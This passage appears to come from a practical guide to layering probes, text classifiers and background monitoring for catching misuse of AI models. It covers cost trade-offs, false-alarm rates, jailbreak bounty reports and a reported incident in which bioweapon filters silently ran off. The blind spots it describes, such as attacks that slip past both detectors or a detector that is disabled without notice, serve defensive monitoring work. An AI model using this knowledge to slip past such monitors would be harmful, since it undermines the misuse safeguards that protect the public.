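A company that plans to use a probe should install a text classifier first, because the probe needs labelled examples from the particular model it will monitor, and the classifier can supply those labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on a text classifier's scores and found that about a quarter of their training exchanges were enough. Once the probe works, the company can put it in front of the classifier and run the classifier only on traffic the probe flags. When the company switches to a new model, it should run the classifier on all traffic again until it has trained a new probe.

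Attacks that the probe doesn't escalate are the hardest failures to notice because they leave no flag. The company can look for them by sending a random 0.5% of unescalated traffic to the classifier, which adds about 9% to the bill at the costs in the table. If the classifier starts to flag more of this sample, either the traffic has changed or someone has found a way past the probe. This check misses attacks that get past both detectors, so the company also needs planted tests and outside red-teamers.

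### A frontier developer

A frontier developer can read activations, text and reasoning, and it can compare activity across many customers, subject to its privacy commitments. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several classifiers at once, each detecting a particular kind of harm, alongside human review. Ten classifiers that each flag 0.05% of harmless traffic could together flag up to 0.5%, so the developer needs to limit the false alarm rate of the whole set as well as that of each classifier.

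For the most dangerous subjects, the developer should first install a detector that can stop an answer partway, with a probe and a text classifier arranged as in Anthropic's production system. It should add background monitoring soon after, because monitoring can find misuse that live detectors miss and provide examples for retraining them.

A developer at this scale will hear about some failures from outsiders, as Anthropic did from Amazon. Anthropic now invites researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Other failures appear when one detector flags what another missed.

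Even a good detector fails if it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the lack of flags looked the same as a lack of attacks. A developer can catch this kind of failure by regularly sending a harmless test phrase, which every detector must flag, through every route to the model. If the flag doesn't arrive, the software should alert an engineer.
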